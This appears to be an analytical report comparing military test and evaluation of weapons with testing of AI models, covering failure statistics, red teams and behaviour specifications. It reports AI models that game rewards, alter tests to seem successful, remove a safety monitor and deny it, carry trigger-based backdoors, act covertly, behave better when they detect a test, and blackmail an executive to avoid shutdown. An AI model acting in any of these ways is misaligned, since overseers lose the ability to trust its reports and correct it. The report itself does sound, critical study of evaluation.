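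The Patriot also failed validation, because its designers had planned for it to run for a few hours and the Army needed it to run for days. But nothing in its development pushed it towards that gap between design and need. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, constantly pushes towards such gaps because it strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward. If covering an object earns a robot arm as much reward as grasping it and is easier to learn, training will tend to produce an arm that covers objects. A check that would give good evidence about an ordinary product may therefore give little evidence about a system that has had thousands of chances to find a way round it.

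Whether the comparison with validation holds also depends on what counts as the requirement. Suppose a model rewrites the automatic tests for a payroll program. If the requirement is to pass those tests, the model has met it. If the requirement is that the program calculates wages correctly, the model has failed ordinary verification, and an independent tester with new tests would soon discover this. The defence practice of separating testers from developers works well against this kind of cheating, but it would help less with the grasping arm if the independent tester looked through the same camera.

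### A correct requirement and a wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to translate. It means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. The game agent did this in 2022 when it learned to go right instead of going to the coin. The researchers' objective was correct, and the agent reached the coin whenever the coin was in its usual place. The agent did not exploit a loophole in the objective or fool an evaluator.

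A defence tester could reply that the agent, like the Patriot at Dhahran, was outside its operating envelope, because a level with the coin in a different place was a new condition. This is a fair description, and it suggests a sensible remedy, which is to vary the coin's position during training and testing.

However, the Patriot lost the ability to do its job as the hours passed, whereas the agent could still run and jump as well as before but used these skills to go to the wrong place. The Patriot's limit was also easier to specify, because running time is an obvious thing to measure and engineers could have set a numerical limit on it. The agent's designers would have had to guess that the coin's position mattered, rather than its colour, the scenery or anything else that stayed the same in training. An operating envelope covers conditions that engineers think are relevant, but a learned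 goal can depend on a condition they never considered.

The tester could also rightly call this inadequate validation, since moving the coin once would have revealed the problem. But the missing test is easy to name once someone has seen the failure. The two systems also have to be repaired differently. The Patriot's programmers could find the places where they had left out the better time conversion and add it. The agent has no line of code containing the instruction to go right, so its developers have to retrain it and then find out what it has learned instead.

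CNAS suggests a military version, in which a system trained for tactical success disregards the risk of escalation. Suppose that in every training exercise the side that won the battle also ended the crisis. A system that had learned to win battles would behave exactly like one that had learned to end crises, until it met a crisis that winning a battle would make worse. It would pass every exercise, even if its designers had written a flawless requirement about ending crises.

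### Reward hacking in frontier models

Developers used to build most of a language model's abilities by training it to predict text, which does not directly reward it for finishing a task. Since late 2024, according to CNAS, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. This gave models more opportunity to learn shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, both released in the first half of 2025, were especially prone to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, occasionally changed the tests to appear to have completed a programming task, even when instructed not to. All these models are now more than a year old.

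In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to hack rewards affects a model's behaviour on other tasks. According to CNAS's summary, a model that learns to hack rewards in one setting can become more prone to sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious activities elsewhere. After standard safety training, the models seemed aligned on prompts similar to those used in that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. The coin agent showed the same pattern, but here the narrow lesson came from the training that was supposed to fix the problem.

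CNAS describes a surprising remedy, in which developers told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The hacking then did not lead to wider misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that these models did not learn to treat hacking as misbehaviour, so they did not learn to misbehave in general. Developers could then discourage the hacking itself through the instructions they gave the model in use.

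These findings conflict with an assumption behind ordinary requirements that a mistake in one requirement mostly affects what that requirement covers. If a contract sets the weight limit for a radio too high, the army gets a heavy radio, but its encryption is no worse. Carelessly scoring a model's programming exercises during training, however, may change how it treats a request to help a criminal. It isn't clear how much of this happens outside experiments, and CNAS notes that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in use. But a buyer who wants to rule it out has to know how the developer trained and scored the model, which may not be clear from the finished product.

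### Behaviour documents as requirements

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its version, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company wants the document to be "coherent, testable" and consistent with its mission. Under the Pentagon's guidebook, a requirement should be specific, verifiable, clear and consistent, among other things. These qualities are a useful standard for judging the Model Spec.

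Parts of the Spec meet this standard fairly well. It has hard rules that no user can change, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb, and a tester can try to make the model break them. It also has defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. For instance, a model should not normally insult people, but it may insult a user who asks for it as a joke. An order of authority settles conflicts between instructions.

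Many of OpenAI's rules come with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. When a user asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan, for example, it is acceptable to start helping with the plan but not to begin by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI wants one person to be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt and another to recognise whether it is within the rules, which is much the same as what an engineer would ask of a requirement.

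Other parts only list things to consider. A model should limit side effects by avoiding irreversible actions and keeping its actions proportionate to the task, but it should also finish quickly and effectively. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop". Any tester would fail that assistant, but two testers reading the same guidance could disagree if it deleted only the duplicates or moved two hundred files into a folder called "Old".

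With its March article, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Newer models complied more than older ones. OpenAI believes most of this improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging old models by newer rules. These tests are a form of verification, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. Alignment researchers would recognise this limit.

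OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also dropped most of the rules about style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Nobody can describe every situation in advance, and the Pentagon's guidebook calls for measurable goals and recorded assumptions to deal with the same problem. A tester can't measure "care" directly, so someone would have to derive checkable statements from it and then show that a model which satisfied them was in fact showing care.

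The new examples may not help much with this. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of them have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. Such examples make weak tests, because a model that had learned the wrong goal would probably pass them too. Mowshowitz also judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the revision may have changed the Spec's testability less than the new headings suggest.

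The Spec also has no operating envelope in the engineering sense. It covers a model's behaviour across an enormous range of requests and, as OpenAI points out, does not describe the whole product, which includes monitoring and other safeguards. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that evaluating the safety of general-purpose models had become intractable because they had so many possible uses, and therefore so many risks. She proposed defining the operating conditions for a chosen use and assessing the risks within them.

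OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects its models to achieve within about three months, and it says that current models do not fully comply. A military buyer can refuse a radio that misses a requirement, but OpenAI writes the Spec, trains the model and designs the main tests itself. The Spec is therefore closer to a public statement of intent than to a contract. It still helps OpenAI's customers tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed, a week before the October revision, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Because the Spec includes a commitment to honesty, a reader can at least be sure that OpenAI did not intend the denial.

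Defence engineers can use published standards when they write requirements, including one for describing robot tasks, although according to the guidebook the standards now under development cover only simple tasks. By contrast, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing behaviour documents and identified eight open problems.

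A military office that buys a model will therefore have to write requirements for how it will use the model. If it wants summaries of aircraft maintenance logs, it could require each summary to include every fault marked as critical to safety, cite the entry for each one and flag any entry the model could not read. Testers could check this against logs whose faults they already know. But one of those logs might contain a note in which a mechanic admits to signing off a repair that was never done. The office would probably have no requirement for that, so the model's response to the note would depend on what it had learned in training.

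## What a passed test shows

Suppose the office that wants summaries of maintenance logs tests a model on 300 logs whose faults it already knows, and every summary is right. How much this shows depends on where the logs came from, whether the developer had already trained the model on them, and whether the office will use the same model in service. Defence testers have written procedures that address most of these issues, though not yet for language models.

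### How the Pentagon tests an AI system

The procedures are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. It concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as sonar images that someone has marked "mine" or "rock". A navy testing its underwater mine-hunter in this way would need four sets of images:

- Developers train the model on the *training dataset*. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance.
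- Developers use the *validation dataset*, which comes from the same population, to see how well the model is learning and to adjust the training settings.
- Developers and testers share the *test dataset* and measure the finished model on it, so that both measure it in the same way.
- Testers keep the *independent test dataset* from the developers. It has no image in common with the other sets and has to represent real operations, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

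Testers withhold the last set because developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to. If developers train fifty versions and keep the one with the best score on the shared images, part of that score is luck. The withheld images give a fairer measure of the chosen version.

Two of the usual measures are *recall* and *precision*. Suppose the withheld images contain 100 mines, and the model marks 120 objects as mines, of which 90 are. Its recall is 90 per cent because it found 90 of the 100 mines. Its precision is 75 per cent because 90 of the 120 objects it marked were mines. A requirement to find nine in ten mines concerns only recall, so this model would meet it even though it would also send the sailors to investigate 30 rocks.

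Under the manual, testers may test the model alone, but they must test it inside the whole system. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, for example, and testers have to consider how this affects its performance. They also have to find out whether the sailors can predict what the vehicle will do, and whether the sailors notice and react when it does something unexpected.

Some of these trials are live, with a real crew and a real vehicle in a harbour. In others, sailors operate a simulated vehicle, or software simulates the sailors as well. Simulation lets testers try conditions that are rare or dangerous, such as a sonar failure while the vehicle is under a ferry. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and recommends comparing simulation predictions with physical test results.

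Testing continues after the navy starts using the vehicle. Testers have to help detect *data drift*, a change in the inputs over time, for example if an enemy laid a new type of mine or a river filled the harbour with silt. The programme manager has to decide in advance which kinds of change will trigger new tests.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI". Current language models fall under the first two exclusions, since they are generative and their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

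The exclusions were still in force in the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 2026, shows the manual with its original date and no changes. In March, DOT&E had announced that it would re-examine and overhaul the department's test policy, guidance and manuals.

Use of generative AI has spread quickly. More than a million personnel were already using GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, in February 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The department had reported 378 AI uses by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Those GAO examined included target recognition, which suits the manual's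 methods, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), which generally does not. The exclusions do not forbid anyone to use these systems.

### How many trials without a failure

A calculation shows how much a run of successful trials can prove. Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and no trial affects another. Each trial then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) begins from the same model.

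A tester wants to show that the failure rate is below *p*. If it were really *p* or higher, the system would still have some chance of getting through all *n* trials by luck, but that chance would be at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester therefore chooses enough trials to bring it down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

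*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.001, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For small values of *p*, the number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by *p*.

Safety engineers often state targets as *safety integrity levels*, which limit how often a safety function may fail when something calls on it. Khlaaf and Myers West give the limits for the four levels, and the rule gives the number of trials for each:

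| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The office with 300 correct summaries can therefore claim, at best, that the model gets fewer than one log in a hundred wrong. A mine-hunter that finds 29 dummy mines in a row has shown that it finds at least nine in ten. An army that fires 20 expensive missiles without a failure has shown only that fewer than about 14 per cent of such missiles fail.

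The 95 per cent describes the test. A system with a failure rate of exactly *p* would pass by luck one time in twenty, but a system that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good. For example, if a tester sees only bad systems, every system that passes is bad.

A single failure also raises the number of trials a tester needs to show a failure rate below one in a thousand, from 2,995 to about 4,740. The tester cannot just have the fault repaired and leave the failure out of the count, because the earlier trials tested the system as it was before the repair.

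### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation sets some targets that no test programme could reach. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for ten billion hours before failing. They calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
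|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

The targets are more reasonable than they look. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that system is only one of many on each aircraft.

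Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system's estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time after its 40th failure to 1,054 after its 130th. The system had become almost four times as reliable, but the testers had needed nearly twelve times as much running time to reach that point. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

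Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, testing it to the aviation standard would take 16 days. This helps somewhat with an image recogniser, since a computer can process thousands of stored pictures in the time a drone needs to reach the test range. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Checking is particularly slow for a model that writes summaries.

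Both papers conclude that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining tests with other evidence, such as analysis of the design and a record of good engineering practice, would help but would not be enough for the most demanding targets.

Many military requirements are far less demanding. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept a lower standard of safety than civil operators, because a simple, conservative design would be safer in itself but more exposed to the enemy. Testers can use a few dozen trials to check whether an air defence battery hits eight targets in ten. It is much harder to test that the battery will almost never fire on friendly aircraft, which Patriot batteries did in 2003.

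### What the calculation assumes

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and run under the conditions of use, and the system stays unchanged. AI makes each of these requirements harder to meet.

Trials can easily fail to be independent when the data are pictures. Half an hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 54,000 frames. If a drone's recogniser labels every frame correctly, a tester who counts each frame as a trial will claim a failure rate below one in ten thousand. But if the video shows only twelve vehicles, each appearing in thousands of nearly identical frames, the test is closer to twelve independent trials. Twelve successes show only that the recogniser gets fewer than about 22 per cent of vehicles wrong.

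The system may also change soon after the test. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), most current models do not keep learning in the field, but their performance can change significantly with each update. After retraining a model, developers need *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about ordinary repairs, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse it may be than the old one.

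Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects software updates to arrive within hours or days during a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports his suggestion that each unit might have its own qualified AI testers, because there would be no time to send software back to a central facility. If a unit could run 500 trials a day, 2,995 trials would take six days, and the unit might have a different version by then.

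The requirement that trials come from the conditions of use causes the most trouble. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. An engineer who has put 20 tonnes on a bridge can be fairly sure that it will hold 15. Software tests don't support this kind of inference, because a small difference in the input can lead to a completely different result. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes machine-learning systems as often changing chaotically when their inputs vary slightly.

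A tester can therefore run a very large number of trials and still miss the failure. Thousands of simulated Scud attacks on a freshly restarted Patriot would not have revealed the fault at Dhahran, because it mattered only after the system had been running for hours. The game agent that always moved right would have passed 29,956 levels if the coin had been at the right-hand end of each.

Testers can respond by deliberately including unusual conditions, as they do in the independent test dataset. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes the overall failure rate harder to interpret. Suppose the mine-hunter misses 0.1 per cent of mines in clear water and 30 per cent in silty water. If half the test images show silty water, it will miss about 15 per cent of the mines in the test. In a harbour that is silty one day in ten, it would miss about 3 per cent. The testers can correct the figure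 only if they know how often the harbour is silty.

### A dogfight in simulation and in the air

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed an AI program to fly dogfights, and it easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA and the Air Force then tried AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with people aboard who could switch the AI off and land the aircraft.

Josh Wallin, who wrote a CNAS report on testing AI, said the program no longer performed as it had in the simulator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said the test pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation.

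This brief, second-hand account allows two explanations. The simulator may have modelled the aircraft badly, so that the program's manoeuvres came out differently in the air. Or the program may have flown much as it did in simulation, but with a pilot aboard who would not tolerate it. Wallin's emphasis on the pilots suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. A more accurate model of the aircraft would not have solved that problem, because the simulation didn't include a person with a reason to end the fight early.

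It also isn't obvious which test was closer to the intended use. If the Air Force wants a program that flies alongside a human pilot, the flights were more realistic, and they showed that the program was not ready. If it wants an uncrewed aircraft, the safety pilot was an artificial feature of the test. The pilots may still have been right that the manoeuvres were dangerous, but their discomfort alone would not show that an uncrewed aircraft would fail. Wallin recommended bringing operators into development and testing much earlier, which would at least have let the developers hear the pilots' objections while the program was still in the simulator.

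### Judging that a test is similar enough

Sociologists who study engineering argue that this difficulty affects every test. Trevor Pinch, in *Testing — One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993), pointed out that people care about a test because they take its result to show how the machine works in real use. They can do this only if they judge the test to be similar enough to real use, and the result cannot show whether that judgement is correct.

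Donald MacKenzie described a long argument of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States tested its nuclear missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics asked whether differences in the Earth's gravity along the untested route would throw the warheads off course, and whether the missiles chosen for tests had received special care. Defenders of the programme believed they understood gravity well enough to correct for those differences. A flight along the wartime route was never practical, so the two sides had to argue about how similar the routes were.

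Before regulators approve a jet engine, engineers fire dead birds into it while it runs. John Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) examines engineers' disagreements about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. A mixed flock would be more realistic, but a standard bird makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat the test.

Some judgements of similarity are still better than others. Engineers can measure gravity along a route they have never used for a missile, and compare the damage from test birds with the damage from real ones. Defence testers try to make similar checks for AI. The 2024 manual suggests measuring how closely a test dataset matches the operational environment, and DOT&E wants statistical comparisons between simulations and physical trials.

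The sociologists' argument is nevertheless stronger for learned systems than for engines. Engineers know from physics that a bird's weight and speed matter when it hits an engine and that its colour doesn't. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features affect a neural network's behaviour, and colour may well be one of them. A measure of similarity compares only the features that someone thought to include, so it can miss one that matters.

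### Evaluations without an operating envelope

AI laboratories run two main kinds of test on a new model. A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do, such as whether it can repair a program or find a flaw in a computer network. A *behaviour evaluation* measures what it tends to do, such as whether it flatters users or admits its mistakes. Both usually consist of a set of tasks and a method of marking the answers. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals are a behaviour evaluation with a few examples for each statement in the Spec.

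These tests can be statistically precise. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score on other questions of the same sort would probably be within about two percentage points of 90%. But the questions are not a random sample of what people will ask the model, because nobody has a list of future requests. A navy can at least describe its harbour, but a general-purpose model has no defined range of operating conditions from which a tester could draw representative trials. Testers therefore can't convert the score into a failure rate in use, even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

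A laboratory can run far more trials than a missile tester, but its product also gets far more use. Suppose a laboratory did have representative requests, and its model handled 29,956 of them without a failure. The laboratory could then rule out a failure rate of one in ten thousand or more. If a million people on GenAI.mil each made one request a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100 failures a day. Most might be trivial, such as a badly formatted table, but a summary that leaves out a cracked turbine blade would also count as just one failure.

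The marking can go wrong too. Developers often use another model to mark the answers because people are slow and expensive. If the marker misses one bad answer in five at random, the laboratory can compensate by running about a quarter more trials. But more trials will not help if the marker always misses the same kind of bad answer, just as more video clips would not have exposed the grasping arm.

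### The dispute over general benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks that lets people compare models. Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit for military work. They argue that success at puzzles and other generic tasks does not show how a model will perform in commanding forces, gathering intelligence or finding targets. In their view, testers cannot support claims about a safety-critical system without requirements specific to its application.

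They also reject the claim that a model is safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. A tired mechanic may overlook a fault at the end of a long log, where a supervisor knows to check. A model may overlook one in the middle because of an unusual abbreviation, and the supervisor has no reason to look there. The model could make half as many mistakes as the mechanic, yet more of them could reach the aircraft.

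Developers of general-purpose models can reply that they have no single use to test, and that they must decide whether to release a model before they know what most customers will do with it. Some of their questions are also about the model more than any application, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Such an ability is worth knowing about even if every customer so far has only asked the model to summarise logs, and testing each approved use separately might never reveal it.

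The reply justifies running general evaluations, but not using them to approve a model for a particular job. A steelmaker tests steel without knowing which bridge it will go into, and the bridge's engineers use the results, but they still have to calculate the loads on the bridge and inspect it. They also have a reliable theory of how a beam's strength depends on the strength of its steel. No comparable theory connects a model's score on an exam with its accuracy on aircraft logs, so the office has to measure that accuracy directly.

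The Pentagon's manual excludes language models, but it fits this division fairly well because it requires tests of the whole system and makes tests of the model alone optional. A laboratory's evaluations resemble the optional tests. They could help the office decide which three models to try on its 300 logs. They could also reveal tendencies that 300 ordinary logs might not, such as agreeing with whatever the mechanic wrote.

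This works when an office has a defined task. GenAI.mil gives the same models to a million people, who can choose new tasks daily. Defining each use and its risks first, as Khlaaf proposed, is reasonable for choosing targets but hardly practical for rewriting an email. Between those extremes, someone has to notice when a casual use has become important enough to test, and that will often be the user, who may have no training in testing.

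## Outside attackers and systems that behave differently under test

An average failure rate can mislead a buyer whose enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a mine-hunting vehicle always finds 99 types of mine and always misses the hundredth. If testers lay equal numbers of each type, it misses 1 per cent of the mines. An enemy who learns which type it misses can lay only that type, and the vehicle will miss every mine.

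Defence testers play the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. Alignment researchers also prepare for an adversary, but in their case that adversary may be the system under test.

### An enemy outside the system

In defence doctrine, the adversary is usually someone who interferes with a system from outside. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that an enemy can disrupt, block or falsify the datalinks these systems rely on. An enemy can also fool a machine-learning component by making small, carefully chosen changes to its inputs. A human operator might notice that a reading made no sense, but an autonomous vehicle may have nobody to check. The department also says there are few proven ways to test for these weaknesses.

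The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems requires live-fire testing to include four kinds of attack. An enemy might use them against the mine-hunter as follows:

- *Data poisoning* means manipulating the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model. The enemy might slip sonar images into the training dataset in which mines carry the label "rock".
- *Interrogation* means querying a system to get information out of it. An enemy who captured a vehicle could show it various objects and note which ones it marked.
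- *Evasion* means deceiving a system in use, for example with a mine whose echo resembles a rock's.
- *Extraction*, as security engineers normally use the word, means stealing a model or the data behind it. An enemy with a copy of the model could practise against it.

The manual's glossary defines extraction differently, as using AI to retrieve information from data. That is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack, so a tester who followed the glossary literally would not check whether anyone could steal the model.

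The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is clearer and tells testers to consider "model extraction attacks". It also mentions poisoning of a model's training data and of its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The manual applies to all the department's systems and names natural language processing as one kind of AI, so it covers the language models that the 2024 manual excludes. However, its entry for AI consists of three one-line instructions to "consider" attacks.

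### How a military red team works

A *red team* is a group that plays the enemy. In operational testing, its work supports what DOT&E (2014) called an adversarial assessment, a test of whether a unit equipped with a system can carry out its missions under realistic cyberattack.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) requires the National Security Agency to certify each red team and US Cyber Command to accredit it. When the department is buying a system, the team can test it openly and in cooperation with its owners. On a live network, the team imitates an attacker while only a few trusted people know what it is doing. In a military exercise, it copies the methods of a particular foreign adversary and can disrupt operations as far as the exercise's controllers allow.

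Afterwards the team reports the weaknesses it found, how it exploited them and any effect on the mission. The organisation it attacked then has to plan how and when to fix the weaknesses.

The Department of War's 2026 manual has rules that make it harder for testers to go easy on a system. The test team must be independent of the developers and use the tactics of real attackers, including both the enemy's most likely options and its most dangerous ones. If the team knows that a component will fail, it may not change the test plan for that reason. The team and the system's owner agree beforehand on what the team may and may not attack.

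Red teams find problems that formal authorisation misses. In a 2021 presentation to the defence industry association NDIA, Pentagon officials said that red teams in operational tests, typically using low-level tactics, were successfully attacking systems that had been authorised to operate. Developmental testing had come to focus on obtaining authorisation by scanning for known weaknesses and applying standard settings.

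A red team can still imitate the wrong enemy. The guidebook on autonomous systems says that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats, especially since other countries conceal their capabilities and plans. It recommends that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service.

### Probing a model for harmful answers

AI companies use "red teaming" more loosely, for attempts to make a model produce harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon. Khlaaf objects that, unlike a cybersecurity red team, these attempts do not test anyone's ability to detect and respond to an attack. She suggests calling much of this work boundary testing or stress testing instead, in which engineers look for unusual inputs that cause unknown failures.

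Khlaaf's objection depends on a distinction between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Probing a model for harmful answers is therefore safety work, although its name, "red teaming", comes from security. She worries that this name, like the word "safety", can imply rigour that the work lacks. A military office might assume that a certified, independent team had imitated a known enemy, when a few contractors had spent a week trying to prompt harmful answers.

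The distinction is harder to apply when the person questioning a model is malicious. Someone who tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison is attacking its safeguards, which concerns a security engineer, but the victims are other people, which concerns a safety engineer. Khlaaf allows for this overlap when she says a threat can be a type of hazard. The Pentagon also uses the term "red team" fairly loosely. Its guidebook on autonomous systems calls for red teams to "induce failures" in systems as well as exploit their vulnerabilities.

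### When the system may be the adversary

All these red teams look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit or an unusual input could reveal. Alignment researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to be aligned. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls this *scheming*. If a system schemes, its good test results may be part of the deception.

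An outside attack could produce similar behaviour. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to behave normally until they saw a particular cue, then act harmfully. According to CNAS, these models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. An enemy who poisoned a model's training data could try to plant a similar response to a cue, so defence testers already have a reason to look for behaviour that stays hidden during tests.

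CNAS points out that many of the same tools can help against both poisoning and scheming. But scheming could arise from ordinary training, without an attacker. A security investigator who suspects poisoning can ask who had access to the data and who would benefit. Those questions would not help explain the behaviour if the developer's own training produced it by accident.

### Covert behaviour before and after training

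In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint study of covert actions by AI models. These include withholding or distorting information, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. The researchers found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

They then trained the two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. A set of 26 evaluations gave the models opportunities to act covertly for the sake of a goal. Some goals came from the researchers' instructions, and others were preferences the models had acquired in training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold:

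| Model | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Feakins and colleagues described this result as a reduction in the risk of scheming, which involves a persistent hidden goal. The study measured only covert actions, and a covert action may be a single lie. The percentages don't measure how often the models deceive people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to bring out covert behaviour.

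Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) adds that models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. The researchers could not rule out that this accounted for some of the improvement. It could account for all of the improvement only if o3 recognised, and behaved well in, about 97 per cent of the tests in which it had previously acted covertly. That would be a very large change from one round of training, so the training probably also reduced covert behaviour itself, though the figures alone can't show by how much.

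### Models that notice a test

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month. In some evaluations for misalignment, the model indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, released about four months earlier. Both figures come from CNAS, which took them from Anthropic's documentation. The ability to tell that one is in a test is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly evaluation awareness can grow than of its present level.

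A model that remarks that a scenario looks artificial isn't misbehaving, and it might then do exactly what it would have done anyway. To find out whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic inhibited parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with that awareness, and the model became more prone to misbehave. This is stronger evidence than the model's remarks because it suggests that recognising tests had been suppressing some misbehaviour. It isn't conclusive, since inhibiting parts of a neural network may affect other abilities too.

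An ordinary buyer would need access to the model's internal workings to repeat the experiment. The Pentagon's 2024 manual tells testers to seek contracts that give them access to a model's trained parameters, but the manual doesn't apply to language models.

CNAS reports that more reinforcement learning seems to increase evaluation awareness dramatically. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that models' ability to recognise tests may be improving faster than researchers' ability to test them. He also described models that produce hundreds of pages of reasoning before answering, including strange passages that people cannot interpret.

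Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested only because the suspicion appears in its written reasoning. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise models whose reasoning reveals misalignment, developers may hide the problem instead of fixing it. A buyer who required a model never to mention tests would create a similar incentive. The model might stop mentioning them but still behave differently when it recognised one.

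### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Some of the most alarming results come from situations that models are unlikely to face. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models worked in simulated companies, where they could read employees' emails and send their own. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company might shut the model down. Leading models regularly tried to blackmail the executive.

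Critics called these scenarios unrealistic. The researchers acknowledged that a model in real use would be unlikely to encounter so many prompts to misbehave at once. CNAS considers the criticism reasonable.

CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits how confident a developer can be about the system's behaviour elsewhere. Defence testers also use unusual conditions to find faults. Neither the failure rate in those tests nor the rate of blackmail in an experiment is a forecast of how often failures will occur in use.

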